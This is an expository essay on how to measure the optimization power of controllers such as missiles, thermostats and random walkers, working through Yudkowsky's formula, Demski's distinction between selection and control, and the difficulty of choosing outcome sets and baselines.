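# Measuring the optimization power of a controller that takes only one path

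## Optimization power and the controller that gets one run

Optimization power measures how far a process pushes the outcome up a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to compare very different things on one scale, such as a search algorithm, a chess program, natural selection and a team of engineers, without first settling whether any of them thinks. The usual version comes from two short essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, published in 2008. It scores a process by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one the process brought about.

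Measuring optimization power requires a set of possible outcomes, and for some processes we can inspect that set directly. A guided missile is harder to score because it flies once and lands in one place. Whoever scores the flight has to supply the other places it might have landed and the probability of each. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, pointed this out in 2019.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

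Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gives the recipe. List the possible outcomes. Count those that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, including that one, and divide by the length of the whole list. The fraction is the chance that a blind pick from the list would have done equally well or better. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the optimization power in bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

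Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the maximum for eight outcomes, and the worst would score 0, because every outcome is at least as good. Each extra bit halves the target, so a process that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. The score uses a logarithm because interesting targets are usually far smaller than one in a million. For example, a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters will not come close to producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

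Counting works only if the outcomes are finite in number and deserve equal weight. Otherwise the measure needs a weight for each outcome, and in Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the weights are the probabilities the outcomes would have had with no optimization going on. The score then becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, in the absence of optimization)

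If one of the top two of the eight outcomes occurs without optimization only once in 64 times, the second best counts as 6 bits instead of 2. Those probabilities are an example of a baseline, the unoptimized case to which we compare the actual outcome. Probabilities depend on a state of knowledge, which raises another difficulty.

The measure depends only on the order of the outcomes, so second place scores 2 bits whether it was nearly as good as first or barely better than third. It also ignores the time and resources used. A reader of *Optimization* complained that this would usually make a brute-force search through every candidate the best algorithm. Yudkowsky does suggest in the essay dividing the power by the resources used, but as a measure of intelligence, not of optimization power. Another reader thought that finding the highest peak in a landscape of many hills ought to count for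 more than climbing a single hill, even when the two summits are equally rare. The measure gives both the same score because it depends only on how much of the space lies at or above the point reached. It leaves out how hard the landscape is to search, which depends on who is searching it.

The number of bits does not directly measure the strength of the evidence that an optimizer was at work, though Yudkowsky does connect the two. Suppose we know that any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, as a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out, even though chance alone would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 times.

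Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact values outside small, formal problems. He offers the measure as an ideal to approximate, as statisticians treat exact Bayesian updating. We can't count the rearrangements of a book that are as good as *Hamlet*, for example, because we lack the computing power. But Demski objects that for the missile, it's unclear what we would count even with unlimited computing power.

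### Selection and control

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They worried that training a neural network might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective nobody chose, so they needed to define an optimizer. Their definition depends on a system's internal workings. An optimizer searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer, though the person who designed it is.

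Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thought this covered only selection, one of two things people mean by optimization. A selection process can try many candidates, score each one, and output the best it found. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that proposes a candidate (a setting of the weights in a neural network, say), scores it, and repeats this for many rounds before outputting a single answer. The process can try any candidate at any time, and trying one does not change how good the next one is. A terrible candidate in round 40 wastes only a little computing time.

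The other case is control, where a controller acts on the world as events unfold and realises only one run, the sequence of states that actually occurs. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, whose sensors detect heat and whose actuators steer it. The missile's policy is the rule that fixes which action it takes in each situation. The policy covers many situations that never arise on a given flight, and the run is what the policy and the world together produce on that flight. A bad turn early on can't be undone, and it limits the turns available later. The missile gets partial feedback throughout the flight, but the full result arrives only once, too late to be of use.

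Yudkowsky's measure suits simulated annealing well. The candidates are settings of the weights, and the score is a function in the code. For a baseline, we can draw candidates at random and score them. If 3 out of 1,000 random candidates do at least as well as the algorithm's output, the measure gives about 8.4 bits. If none out of 10,000 does, the sample gives only a lower bound (a little under 12 bits at 95% confidence), and we can draw more candidates to tighten it.

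Demski calls this situation "fairly objective", and the qualifier "fairly" seems right. Somebody still has to choose how to draw the random weights, and drawing them evenly from a range will give a different fraction from concentrating them around zero. But that choice is explicit, and anyone with the code can build any candidate and test it.

### Scoring a single flight

To apply the recipe to the missile, suppose it hits the ground five metres from a lorry with a hot engine, and we rank landing places by their distance from the lorry. If every point within five kilometres of the lorry counts equally as a possible landing place, one millionth of that area is at least as good as the spot the missile hit, which gives a score of 20 bits. If only points within 500 metres count, the share is one in ten thousand and the same flight scores about 13 bits. Either circle is defensible. The large one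 might be all the ground within the missile's range, and the small one the area where a missile fired in roughly that direction could be expected to land.

All the other landing places are counterfactual, meaning the missile would have landed there only if something had been different. A single flight contains no record of them. Demski treats this as the central difficulty, since the missile's target is small only compared with possibilities that someone has to define.

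He adds that it is less clear what the unoptimized baseline should be. For simulated annealing it was a random candidate. For the missile it might be a flight with the fins locked straight, a flight with the fins moving at random, or no launch at all, and each gives a different chance of landing within five metres of the lorry. With no launch the chance is zero, and the formula returns infinity. A full set of probabilities over landing places settles both the baseline and the set of possibilities. The two choices are separate when someone can list what might have happened but has no idea how likely each outcome was, which is probably the more common situation.

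The goal may also be missing. We chose to rank the landing places by distance from the lorry, and that ranking need not correspond to anything in the missile. Demski compares an ordinary thermostat, which stores its target temperature, with an imagined one whose many sensors and actuators are wired together so that no single part holds the target. Plants, another of Demski's examples, achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of what they are achieving. An observer can try to infer such a system's goal from its behaviour, though this has its own problems. The observer can instead treat the goal as a setting and measure the controller's power relative to different goals, in which case there is no fact about which goal is correct.

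A remark in Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) makes this look worse for the measure. Ngo observes that a rocket locked on to a target keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects when it isn't, without working out how good or bad it would be to miss in each direction. So even where we can identify a target inside the machine, there may be no ranking of the misses, and "at least as good as" has no meaning without one. Suppose an aircraft drops a burning flare and a heat-seeking missile hits the flare. The flight was excellent if we rank outcomes by closeness to the hottest object around, but a failure if we rank them by damage to the aircraft.

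For these reasons Demski calls the measurement of a controller "very subjective". Two people can agree on every physical fact about the flight and still arrive at different scores without either making a mistake. But once they agree on the possibilities, the baseline and the ranking, the score is as well defined as it was for simulated annealing. Demski still thinks it may be possible to invent a measure of "control power" that would rate a bottle cap very low and a thermostat high, whether or not the thermostat does any searching. Yudkowsky's formula alone won't do that, because it gives the cap a high score if we compare a capped bottle lying on its side with an uncapped one.

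John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, goes further than Demski and holds that counterfactuals exist only in models, and therefore so do objectively defined search spaces. He redraws the distinction as one between optimizing over things in a model, as a route-finder does with a street map, and optimizing over things in the world, as he thinks the missile and the thermostat do. In his example, we search a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. We can compare the actual rocks on a balance, or weigh them all first and search a spreadsheet, and the steps of the search are the same either way.

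The rocks are a slightly awkward example for Wentworth's stronger claim, because the pile exists in the world and we need almost no theory to work out what share of its rocks would have been as good a choice. His claim does hold for the missile, which flies only once, so its other possible flights exist only in a model of how missiles fly.

### A chess program, measured twice

Some systems combine what Demski calls selection and control. His example is a chess program, which is a controller because it has to play well in a game that happens once, where every move matters. But it chooses each move by searching through a huge number of continuations in an internal model of the game, evaluating them, and playing the move that comes out best. Demski says that putting a selection process inside a controller is the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

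The program therefore has two scores. If a position has 32 legal moves and the program plays the one its own evaluation ranks highest, with no ties, it scores 5 bits, because only one move in 32 ranks that high. We can calculate this score because the rules give the legal moves and the program's memory holds the evaluations. But the program would still score 5 bits if its evaluation were bad and the move lost the queen, because the score depends only on the program's own ranking, and the search can do only as well as the model it uses.

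Success in the actual game is a separate quantity, and its score depends on the baseline. If the program beats a competent opponent, the score is enormous compared with random legal moves, which would almost never have won. Compared with an average club player in the program's place, the score might be 2 or 3 bits. The opponent would also have answered different moves differently, so the score depends on games that nobody played. Chess is a relatively easy case because the rules determine which positions are possible, and if the opponent is also a program, we can replay the game. A missile over a battlefield has neither advantage. Demski says that conflating the two scores looks to him like confusing a map with its territory.

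It is also not entirely clear whose optimization power we are measuring. Yudkowsky discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He notes that its programmers did their work once, while the machine had to optimize every game afresh. If we use a player who moves at random as the baseline, we credit the machine with everything the programmers put into it.

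Demski points out that a selection process can also contain a control problem. A search algorithm with a limited budget has to choose what to evaluate next, and it can't undo an evaluation to recover the budget it used. So we can judge clearly how good the output of simulated annealing was, but it is much harder to judge how well the algorithm used its budget on a particular run, because that requires some notion of how else it might have used it.

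### Kinds of object or kinds of analysis

Demski does not formally define the distinction between selection and control. He tests several definitions in the essay, but none satisfies him. One is that selection processes get perfect feedback and controllers get poor feedback. However, the standard method for training neural networks uses imperfect feedback and still looks like selection, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another is that in control, each choice changes the value of later choices. This fails for the multi-armed bandit, a textbook problem about a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. Pulling one lever does not change the other machines, yet Demski counts the problem as control because every pull wins or loses real money.

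Demski prefers the definition that only the final result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. This definition doesn't fit natural selection, which he regards as an obvious selection process but which has no final result. One reader replied that evolution also fails most of the other items on Demski's list. For instance, earlier organisms make up much of the environment in which later ones must survive, so past choices change how good the present options are.

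Towards the end he wonders whether selection and control are two kinds of analysis that can apply to the same system, rather than two kinds of system. Viewed from the inside, training a neural network is selection, because it tries many settings of the weights and each has a score. When we ask how the finished network will do on new data, we are treating the training as a controller with a single shot. A disagreement under Ngo's essay fits this reading rather well. Ngo describes a school student who wants to run a major company as selecting between plans, and a reader objects that this is control, since the student will only get to have one career. Both descriptions seem fine, since Ngo's is about comparing plans and the reader's is about the life that follows.

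One of the mesa-optimization paper's authors ("mesa-optimizer" is that paper's word for a trained model that is itself an optimizer) endorsed the idea in a comment on Demski's essay and explained why the paper had considered only search. The commenter argued that a system that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective when given a very different input, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. If that is right, counterfactual claims about selectors are better supported than those about controllers, because a selector has an explicit objective to extrapolate from. The commenter had little confidence in this argument, and added that the paper's authors would have preferred a distinction based on behaviour alone, since behaviour is what causes harm, but had failed to find one. Demski described himself in 2019 as still somewhat confused about the matter,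 but *Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) again splits optimization into a selection variant and a control variant.

If selection and control are kinds of analysis, the difficulty with measuring the missile arises for any system when we try to measure how much it did in the world on one particular occasion. To do this for a chess program or a freshly trained network, we also have to supply a set of possibilities, a baseline and perhaps a goal. Some later proposals address a different question. Alex Flint's definition of optimization, for example, keeps the controller in place and varies the starting point.

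This also means we can analyse the missile as a selection process. Engineers can put its policy in a simulator with 10,000 randomly generated policies, fly them all at the same lorry, and count how many land within five metres. The set of possibilities is then explicit, the baseline is a random draw, the ranking is specified in code, and the score is as objective as the one for simulated annealing. But the score is for the simulated missile, and whether it holds for the real one depends on whether the simulator accurately models flights that never took place.

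## Which outcomes count as possible

A target is small only relative to a set of alternatives and a way of counting them. The missile's score dropped from 20 bits to 13 when we shrank the circle in which it might have landed. The same thing happens in a system simple enough to describe completely, so the drop can't be due only to our ignorance about missiles.

### Ten steps to the right

A walker takes ten steps along a line, each one unit left or right. We rank outcomes by how far right the walker ends up, and this walker steps right every time.

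After ten steps, a walker can be at any of 11 positions, spaced two units apart from ten units left to ten units right. If it ends at the far right, no other position is as good, so Yudkowsky's formula gives log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. If we count paths instead of positions, the same walk scores 10 bits, because only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of steps ends at the far right. The scores differ because more paths end near the middle than at the edges, with 252 ending at the starting point. For the same reason, a walker that ends where it started scores slightly more by positions (0.87 bits) than by paths (0.68 bits).

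If the walker can also stay put but never does, there are 21 possible end positions and 59,049 possible paths. The score rises to 4.39 bits when counted by positions and 15.85 bits when counted by paths, although the walk is the same.

We could also count policies. If the walker can see where it is, a policy assigns an action to each position. To reach the far right, the policy must assign "right" to the start and to each of the next nine positions. One policy in 1,024 does this, so the score is again 10 bits. If the walker can sense only whether it is left of the start, at the start or right of it, there are just eight policies. Two of them lead to the far right, because the action they assign to the left side doesn't matter. The score is then 2 bits.

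| What we count | Left or right | Left, right or stay |
|---|---|---|
| End positions | 3.46 bits | 4.39 bits |
| Paths | 10 bits | 15.85 bits |
| Policies, if the walker sees its position | 10 bits | 15.85 bits |
| Policies, if it senses only its side of the start | 2 bits | 3.17 bits |

Most of *Measuring Optimization Power* is about counting outcomes, but Yudkowsky suggests rating a plan against all possible plans when we know what each plan would lead to and how good that result would be.

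Physicists can count outcomes much more finely, using microstates, which specify the position and motion of every particle. A warm body has vastly more microstates than a cool one. At room temperature, one extra microjoule of heat adds about 350 trillion bits to the logarithm of their number. So if a finish at the far right left a microjoule more heat in the ground than any other finish, nearly all the microstates would belong to that outcome, and the walker would score about 0. If it left a microjoule less, the score would be in the hundreds of trillions.

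Yudkowsky avoids this by separating the things we care about from the rest. In his example, someone forces a switch into the position that saves the world, which releases a little waste heat that nobody cares about. This suggests counting outcomes only as finely as the ranking distinguishes them. The walker would then score 3.46 bits, because we ranked only end positions, not routes.

The rule fails for coins, though. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, ranks three coin flips by the number of heads. The eight sequences fall into four ranks, so the rule gives three heads 2 bits. Altair gives each sequence equal weight and gets 3 bits, which must be right for fair coins, since three heads come up one time in eight. The rule would give a hundred heads in a row less than 7 bits instead of 100. Unlike with coins, we don't know which items are equally likely for a walker,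 which may not be choosing at random.

If the outcomes form a continuum, giving them equal weight can mean several things. *Typical Worlds* (2019) cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's story of a factory that makes cubes, here with edges of up to two centimetres. Suppose smaller cubes are better and a machine makes one with a one-centimetre edge. That cube is in the best half of the edge lengths, the best quarter of the face areas and the best eighth of the volumes, so the machine scores 1, 2 or 3 bits, depending on which quantity we use. The missile has the same problem. We gave equal weight to equal areas of ground, but if we give equal weight to equal distances from the lorry, the score for the smaller circle falls from 13 bits to 6.6.

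Symmetry doesn't settle the matter either. In 1888 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it, and got answers of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 from three apparently fair ways of drawing the chord. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that indifference between cases requires only that the answer stay the same when we rotate the circle, and that every probability from 0 to 1 meets this requirement.

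### Padding the list

A walker could at least choose the "stay" option, but a list of outcomes can also include impossible ones. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post comparing several formulas for optimization power, imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and "a zillion" in which they break in various ways. Anyone who ranks the first outcome highest then looks like a very strong optimizer, just because the laws of physics still hold.

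Suppose we add a million such outcomes to the walker's original list and rank them all below the ordinary ones. The walker at the far right now scores 19.9 bits, and a walker that went left every time scores 16.5 instead of 0. The gap is still 3.46 bits, because adding outcomes at the bottom of the list raises every score by the same amount. The objection is therefore serious for a single score, but these additions don't affect the difference between two scores on the same list. Ranking the million outcomes above the far right is worse, because both walkers then score almost 0 and the gap almost disappears.

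The reader proposed weighting the outcomes by a baseline that gives no weight to those that break the laws of physics. The reader added that people who try to avoid such weights end up choosing some anyway while pretending the choice is objective. The walker example supports this, because counting positions equally gives the path to the far right 252 times the weight of a path back to the start.

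An impossible outcome can change some scores even when outcomes are weighted by probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also considers a version that uses a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. This version measures every utility from that of the worst listed outcome, then calculates the share of expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. If the walker's 11 positions are equally likely and have utilities from 0 to 10, the far right supplies 10/55 of the total, for a score of 2.46 bits. Adding an imaginary catastrophe with a utility of minus one billion and a probability of zero raises the score to 3.46 bits, because the worst listed outcome sets the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* acknowledges that this sensitivity is a defect.

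### Only what was reachable

It seems reasonable to list only outcomes that could have happened. Altair gives the example of a rocket carrying samples from an imaginary planet back to Earth, where an outcome is good if the samples arrive safely and bad otherwise. If we know nothing about the rocket, the possible outcomes might be all the positions in a region of space containing both planets. If we know how much energy the fuel releases, they might be all the outcomes in which it releases that much, or only the orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site.

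The region of space has no natural edge, and doubling its radius adds 3 bits to the measurement. The outcomes with the right energy presumably include an explosion on the launch pad. The orbits come closest to what the rocket could have done, but counting only orbits assumes that the rocket gets off the ground, which is a large part of the achievement. Altair observes that the more we assume about a system, the less surprising its success becomes, and concludes that the measurement is relative to what we care about measuring against.

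Control engineers define reachability exactly. *Basics of Reachability Analysis* defines the reach set as all the states a system can be in at a given time if it starts from a given state at a given earlier time and may use any permitted controls. So we have to choose a starting state and time, a finishing time and a set of permitted controls before we can list the reachable outcomes.

The missile's score depends heavily on the moment from which possible outcomes are counted. At launch, the missile can reach points kilometres apart, but a second before impact it can reach only a small patch of ground. If it has steered well until then, most of that patch is close to the lorry, so a score calculated from the last second will be low.

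The set of controls raises the problem of the unused "stay" again. LaValle (2020), in *Time-limited reachable set*, compares a car that can only drive forwards with one that can also reverse. The second car can reach everything the first can, and more, because it can shuffle sideways as drivers do when they park. If both drivers end up in the space they like best, the driver with the reverse gear will score at least as much as the other, even without ever using it.

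Which outcomes count as possible may also depend on what the controller can sense. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. In a deterministic grid world where the agent senses only its position, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach in a set number of steps. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a ten-by-ten maze in which five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares depending on where it starts. The paper also describes an agent that can push a box. Near the box, the agent has more distinguishable outcomes if it can see the box than if it can't, although its actions produce the same states of the world either way. An agent that also senses every action it has taken can tell all its action sequences apart. Counted this way, our original walker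 has 1,024 reachable outcomes if it remembers its steps and 11 if it knows only its position.

A deeper problem with using the reachable set is that its size measures a controller's options rather than its skill in choosing among them. A walker that gets its favourite outcome scores the logarithm of the number of outcomes it could reach, which equals its empowerment. In the maze, a walker that always got to its favourite square would score 2 bits more from the most open square than from the most cramped one, purely because of the walls. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the control an agent could exercise from a given state and the control a particular policy does exercise. Its example is a hiker on a summit, who has many trails available but may stay there. Neither quantity involves a preference ordering, so neither measures how good the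 outcome was by the hiker's preferences.

We can't restrict the set of possible outcomes so far that no alternatives remain. If we hold fixed the missile's program, the weather and the lorry's position, the missile can land in only one place, so it scores 0 bits however good it is.

### When to stop the clock

A ranking compares states, but a run passes through many of them. Bagiński (2024), in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, asks which one we should score. If the run has a natural end, we can score the last state. Otherwise we have to pick a time or decide when the system has settled, and both choices are free parameters. Suppose our walker takes another ten steps, all to the left. It scores 3.46 bits if we measure at step 10. At step 20 it is back at the start and scores 0.93 bits, because 11 of the 21 possible positions are at least as good.

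We can't average the states along the path, because a ranking doesn't measure how far apart they are. As Bagiński points out, we can only pick one rank, such as the highest, the lowest or the median. The highest rewards a controller for reaching a good state once, and the lowest rewards it for avoiding bad states. If we used the highest rank, a jammed heater that passes through 20 degrees on its way to 35 would get the top score as a thermostat. Splitting the run into episodes doesn't help, because we would then have to decide where to cut and how to score each piece. Bagiński also considers converting every state to bits and adding them up, perhaps with less weight on later times. But this treats bits as amounts of value, and a ranking was attractive because it didn't require such amounts.

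Bagiński quotes Altair's reply that we should never combine the states along a run, because once we know how good the later states are, the earlier ones add nothing. If someone values having been to the top of a mountain, the memory is part of the final state and can be reflected in the ranking. This works for the missile, where we care about the impact. It is less convincing for the thermostat, because people want the room to be comfortable all day. We could include a complete temperature record in the final state and rank the records, but then we would be counting paths instead of positions, because each outcome would be a whole history.

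### Stating the set alongside the score

Perhaps none of this matters as long as we report the set we used. Wong and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, make a similar argument about functional information, which applies Yudkowsky's formula to, for example, RNA molecules ranked by how well they perform some function. A molecule 100 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the best one scores 200 bits. Wong and colleagues accept that the number depends on the function and the environment, but argue that it isn't subjective, because we can specify both objectively. It seems we can specify the list of possible sequences objectively too. A chemist who allowed a fifth, synthetic letter would get 232 bits for the same molecule, but nobody would be misled if the chemist reported the alphabet.

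McDonald gives this reply some philosophical support in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, arguing that causal models are accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. These models use variables and equations to describe what would have happened if something had been different. In one example, a pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory whose paint chips are all scarlet or cyan. If we hold the factory's range of colours fixed, any red chip is scarlet, so Alice would peck at a red chip. If chips could be any colour, a red one might be crimson, and she wouldn't peck at it. McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a space of possibilities. No space is uniquely correct, but once we fix one, it is not up to us what causes what.

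This supports the idea that a relative score can still be a fact. But if McDonald is right, there is no definite answer about what the missile could have caused until we have a space of possibilities. We then can't choose the set by first establishing what the missile could have caused and listing those outcomes.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of relativity is acceptable. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has agency, meaning a capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, always depends on a frame of reference. The frame includes where we draw the system's boundary and what we count as pursuing a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective and not of the system. The objection seems too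 quick, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still a legitimate physical quantity. However, physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames. We can convert the walker's 3.46 bits into 10 because we know every path it could have taken, but to convert a missile's score from landing places to policies, we would have to know where every other policy would have taken it.

Reporting the set works well for comparisons within one system, but much less well for comparisons between systems. If two walkers share a ranking and a list of outcomes, the one further to the right scores more whether we count positions or paths. But suppose someone turns a dial with 16 settings, once, to the best setting. This scores 4 bits whether we count final settings or actions. The dial-turner scores higher than the walker if we count the walker's positions (4 bits to 3.46), but lower if we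 count the walker's paths (4 bits to 10). Reporting all of these scores with their sets still doesn't tell us who did more optimizing.

To answer that, we would need a reason to prefer one set, but Abel and colleagues admit it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. McDonald suggests that in everyday life we probably prefer causal claims that rely only on commonplace background facts, because such claims carry over to new situations. For the missile, that would favour the places such missiles can usually reach over a set that depends on that day's wind. It wouldn't help with the walker, whose positions and paths are equally commonplace.

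## Replacing the controller with an absent, idle, random or average one

A list of outcomes doesn't show how likely each would have been without the controller. The obvious way to find out is to remove the controller, or replace it with something else, and see what happens. Alex Altair found this harder than listing the possible states of the world. In a 2012 post, *mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair asks what "in the absence of" an optimizer could mean. The optimizer's matter might be gone, or it might still be there but not acting, which requires a definition of not acting. Or the optimizer might never have existed. Readers of the post suggested other replacements. Even for a very simple machine, these replacements give scores from zero to infinity.

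### A room that stays at 20°C

Suppose a heater with a thermostat controls a room whose temperature T, in degrees Celsius, changes once per time step:

T(next) = 0.9T + 0.5 + u

Here u is the heat the heater adds, which can be anything from 0 to 3. The thermostat sets u = 1.5 + 0.4(20 − T), so the heater adds 1.5 when the room is at 20°C, more when it is colder and less when it is warmer. The run starts at 20°C and stays there, because 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 20. We prefer temperatures closer to 20°C, but count all temperatures within half a degree of 20°C as equally good.

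To score the thermostat with Yudkowsky's formula, we need the chance that the room would end up within half a degree of 20°C if the replacement controlled the heater. If u never changes, the room eventually settles at 5 + 10u degrees, so a heater that is always off leaves the room at 5°C and one that is always at full power brings it to 35°C.

### Taking the heater away

If we remove the heater but keep the same walls, weather and starting temperature, the room cools to 18.5°C after one step and 10.2°C after ten, and it keeps falling towards 5°C. It never returns to within half a degree of 20°C, so the baseline probability is zero and the score is infinite, as it was for the missile that nobody launched. Any other heater that kept the room at 20°C, however crude, would also score infinity.

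We can avoid infinite scores by giving every outcome a probability above zero. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a room-tidying robot whose builder thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies up. A builder who put the chance at one in a million would give the same robot about 20 bits. The commenter also suggests a controlled experiment in which we set up the same messy room with and without the robot and record what happens each time. Removing the controller has the advantage that we can often try it. However, in one trial without the robot we would only see an untidy room, and we would need thousands of trials to distinguish a chance of 1 in 2,048 from zero.

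Removing a controller also removes the effects of its body. If a person runs the stove instead of a thermostat, and their body adds 0.1 units of heat per step, the room becomes one degree warmer in the long run, whatever they do with the stove. Comparing the room with and without the person counts that degree as part of the person's optimization. Similarly, removing a robot removes an obstacle from the room.

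The score also depends on when the absence begins. One step after the heater vanishes, the room is still at 18.5°C, but if the heater had never existed, the room would have been at 5°C all along. Suppose we accepted any temperature within two degrees of 20°C. At the first step, the thermostat would score 0 bits compared with a heater that has just vanished, and infinity compared with one that never existed. It is hard to say what a world without natural selection, one of Altair's examples, would contain.

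Other people may also respond to the absence, perhaps by bringing in an electric fire. A commenter on Altair's post considered measuring an optimizer's effect on expected utility relative to a world without it, and noted that its power could then be negative if other agents were trying to stop it. For example, if a neighbour opened all the windows whenever the heater came on, the room might be colder with the heater than without it. A negative score seems a fair description of the heater's effect on the room, but it reflects the neighbour's behaviour more than the thermostat's.

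### Leaving it in place but idle

We can avoid the problem of the missing body by leaving the controller in place and replacing its output with a null action, which is an action designated as "doing nothing". However, it is difficult to decide which action that should be.

The obvious idle command for a heater is u = 0, which gives the same 5°C room and infinite score as removal. But if an engineer describes the heater as having a standing output of 1.5 that the thermostat adjusts up or down, doing nothing means making no adjustment. Then u stays at 1.5, the room stays at 20°C and the thermostat scores 0 bits. (Replaying the commands from the actual run would give the same result here, because they were all 1.5.) The machine is the same in both cases, but the score differs because the two descriptions define zero differently.

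For a driver on a motorway, doing nothing could mean letting go of the wheel, holding it where it was, or stopping in the lane. The first ends in a crash, and the second ends in a crash at the next bend. An ordinary driver who gets home safely looks exceptionally good compared with any of these. In a parked car, doing nothing is safe. A null action is a reasonable default only if the situation is safe without anyone's attention, and many controllers exist because their situations are unsafe without it.

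A null-action baseline also undervalues restraint. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 deserves more credit than someone who already has $1,000,000 and does nothing. This seems right if the second person was asleep, but if they turned down twenty fraudulent investments, doing nothing was an achievement, and the baseline gives it 0 bits.

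### Letting it act at random

A commenter on Altair's post proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. In the commenter's example, an AI runs in a sealed box and affects the world only through a network cable that carries a billion bits per second. The AI could send any of 2^1,000,000,000 signals in a second, and the baseline makes them all equally likely. The cable and everything connected to it stay the same.

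Comparing a controller with a random replacement separates skill from physical power. A paralysed person can't raise an arm, but no pattern of nerve signals from that brain would move it, so the random replacement can't raise it either and the person loses nothing by comparison. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on where the damage is. The replacement would share damage to the nerves but might not share damage to the brain. The first commenter replied that this is the point of distinguishing optimization power from power in general, because being in a cell doesn't make a prisoner less intelligent.

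Altair had already considered random output and had three objections. First, many optimizers, such as forest fires and car factories, have no clear boundary or list of possible outputs. Second, treating all outputs as equally likely needs a justification, as we usually know something about the machine. Third, random outputs can be very destructive, which makes them a strange default. In Altair's example, a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car of zero capability stays still.

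The commenter answered that a car directed with zero intelligence is one whose controls someone is fiddling with blindly. The damage comes from connecting a stupid process to a machine that a smart process has already made powerful. I think this answer works well for measuring the driver's skill, but less well for measuring what difference the driver made, since nobody would have let a random number generator drive the car instead.

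For a controller, there is a further question about what a random attempt is. Stuart Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power*, also from 2012, what exactly "a million random tries" means in the usual account of a one-in-a-million solution. Suppose our heater draws a new command between 0 and 3 at every step, with all values equally likely. The commands have a variance of 0.75, and each step keeps 0.9 of the previous deviation from 20°C, so the long-run variance of the temperature is 0.75 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or 3.95. The standard deviation is its square root, about 1.99°C. If we treat the spread as a bell curve, the room is within half a degree of 20 about a fifth of the time, and the thermostat scores about 2.3 bits. (If we restarted the room at 20°C before each random command, a third of the commands would keep it in range, for a score of 1.6 bits.)

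But the heater could also draw one command at random and keep it for the whole run. The room then settles somewhere between 5 and 35°C, with every temperature equally likely. Only one degree of that range is good enough, so the thermostat scores log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. If the heater draws a new command every ten steps and we check the temperature at the end of each ten, the score is 4.3 bits. If it draws a hundred commands within each step, they nearly cancel out, the room hardly moves from 20°C, and the score is about 0.02 bits. All of these heaters choose uniformly from the same range of commands.

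We can also leave the thermostat's rule alone and feed it random temperature readings between 5 and 35°C. Three quarters of these readings push the heater to one of its limits, so the room varies more, and the actual run scores about 3 bits instead of 2.3. So when we use a random baseline, we have to say which signal is random, how it is distributed and how often it changes.

### Averaging over what it could have done

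The same commenter gave a more formal version that uses a utility function. It takes the expected utility of the option the controller chose and subtracts the average expected utility of all its options. Every option counts equally in the average, because the commenter saw no reason to weight them. We already know that the controller chose one option with probability one, and it isn't clear what half an option would be.

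Suppose the utility of a temperature is minus its distance from 20°C, and the heater's options are the constant commands from 0 to 3. The average distance across these options is 7.5 degrees and the thermostat's is zero, so the thermostat scores 7.5. Averaging the outcomes rather than the commands matters because the average command, 1.5, leaves the room at exactly 20°C, and the thermostat would score zero against it.

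Multiplying all utilities by ten would make this score ten times larger without changing anyone's preferences. Another commenter fixed this by dividing by the standard deviation of the options' utilities, which gives the thermostat a score of about 1.73 in any units.

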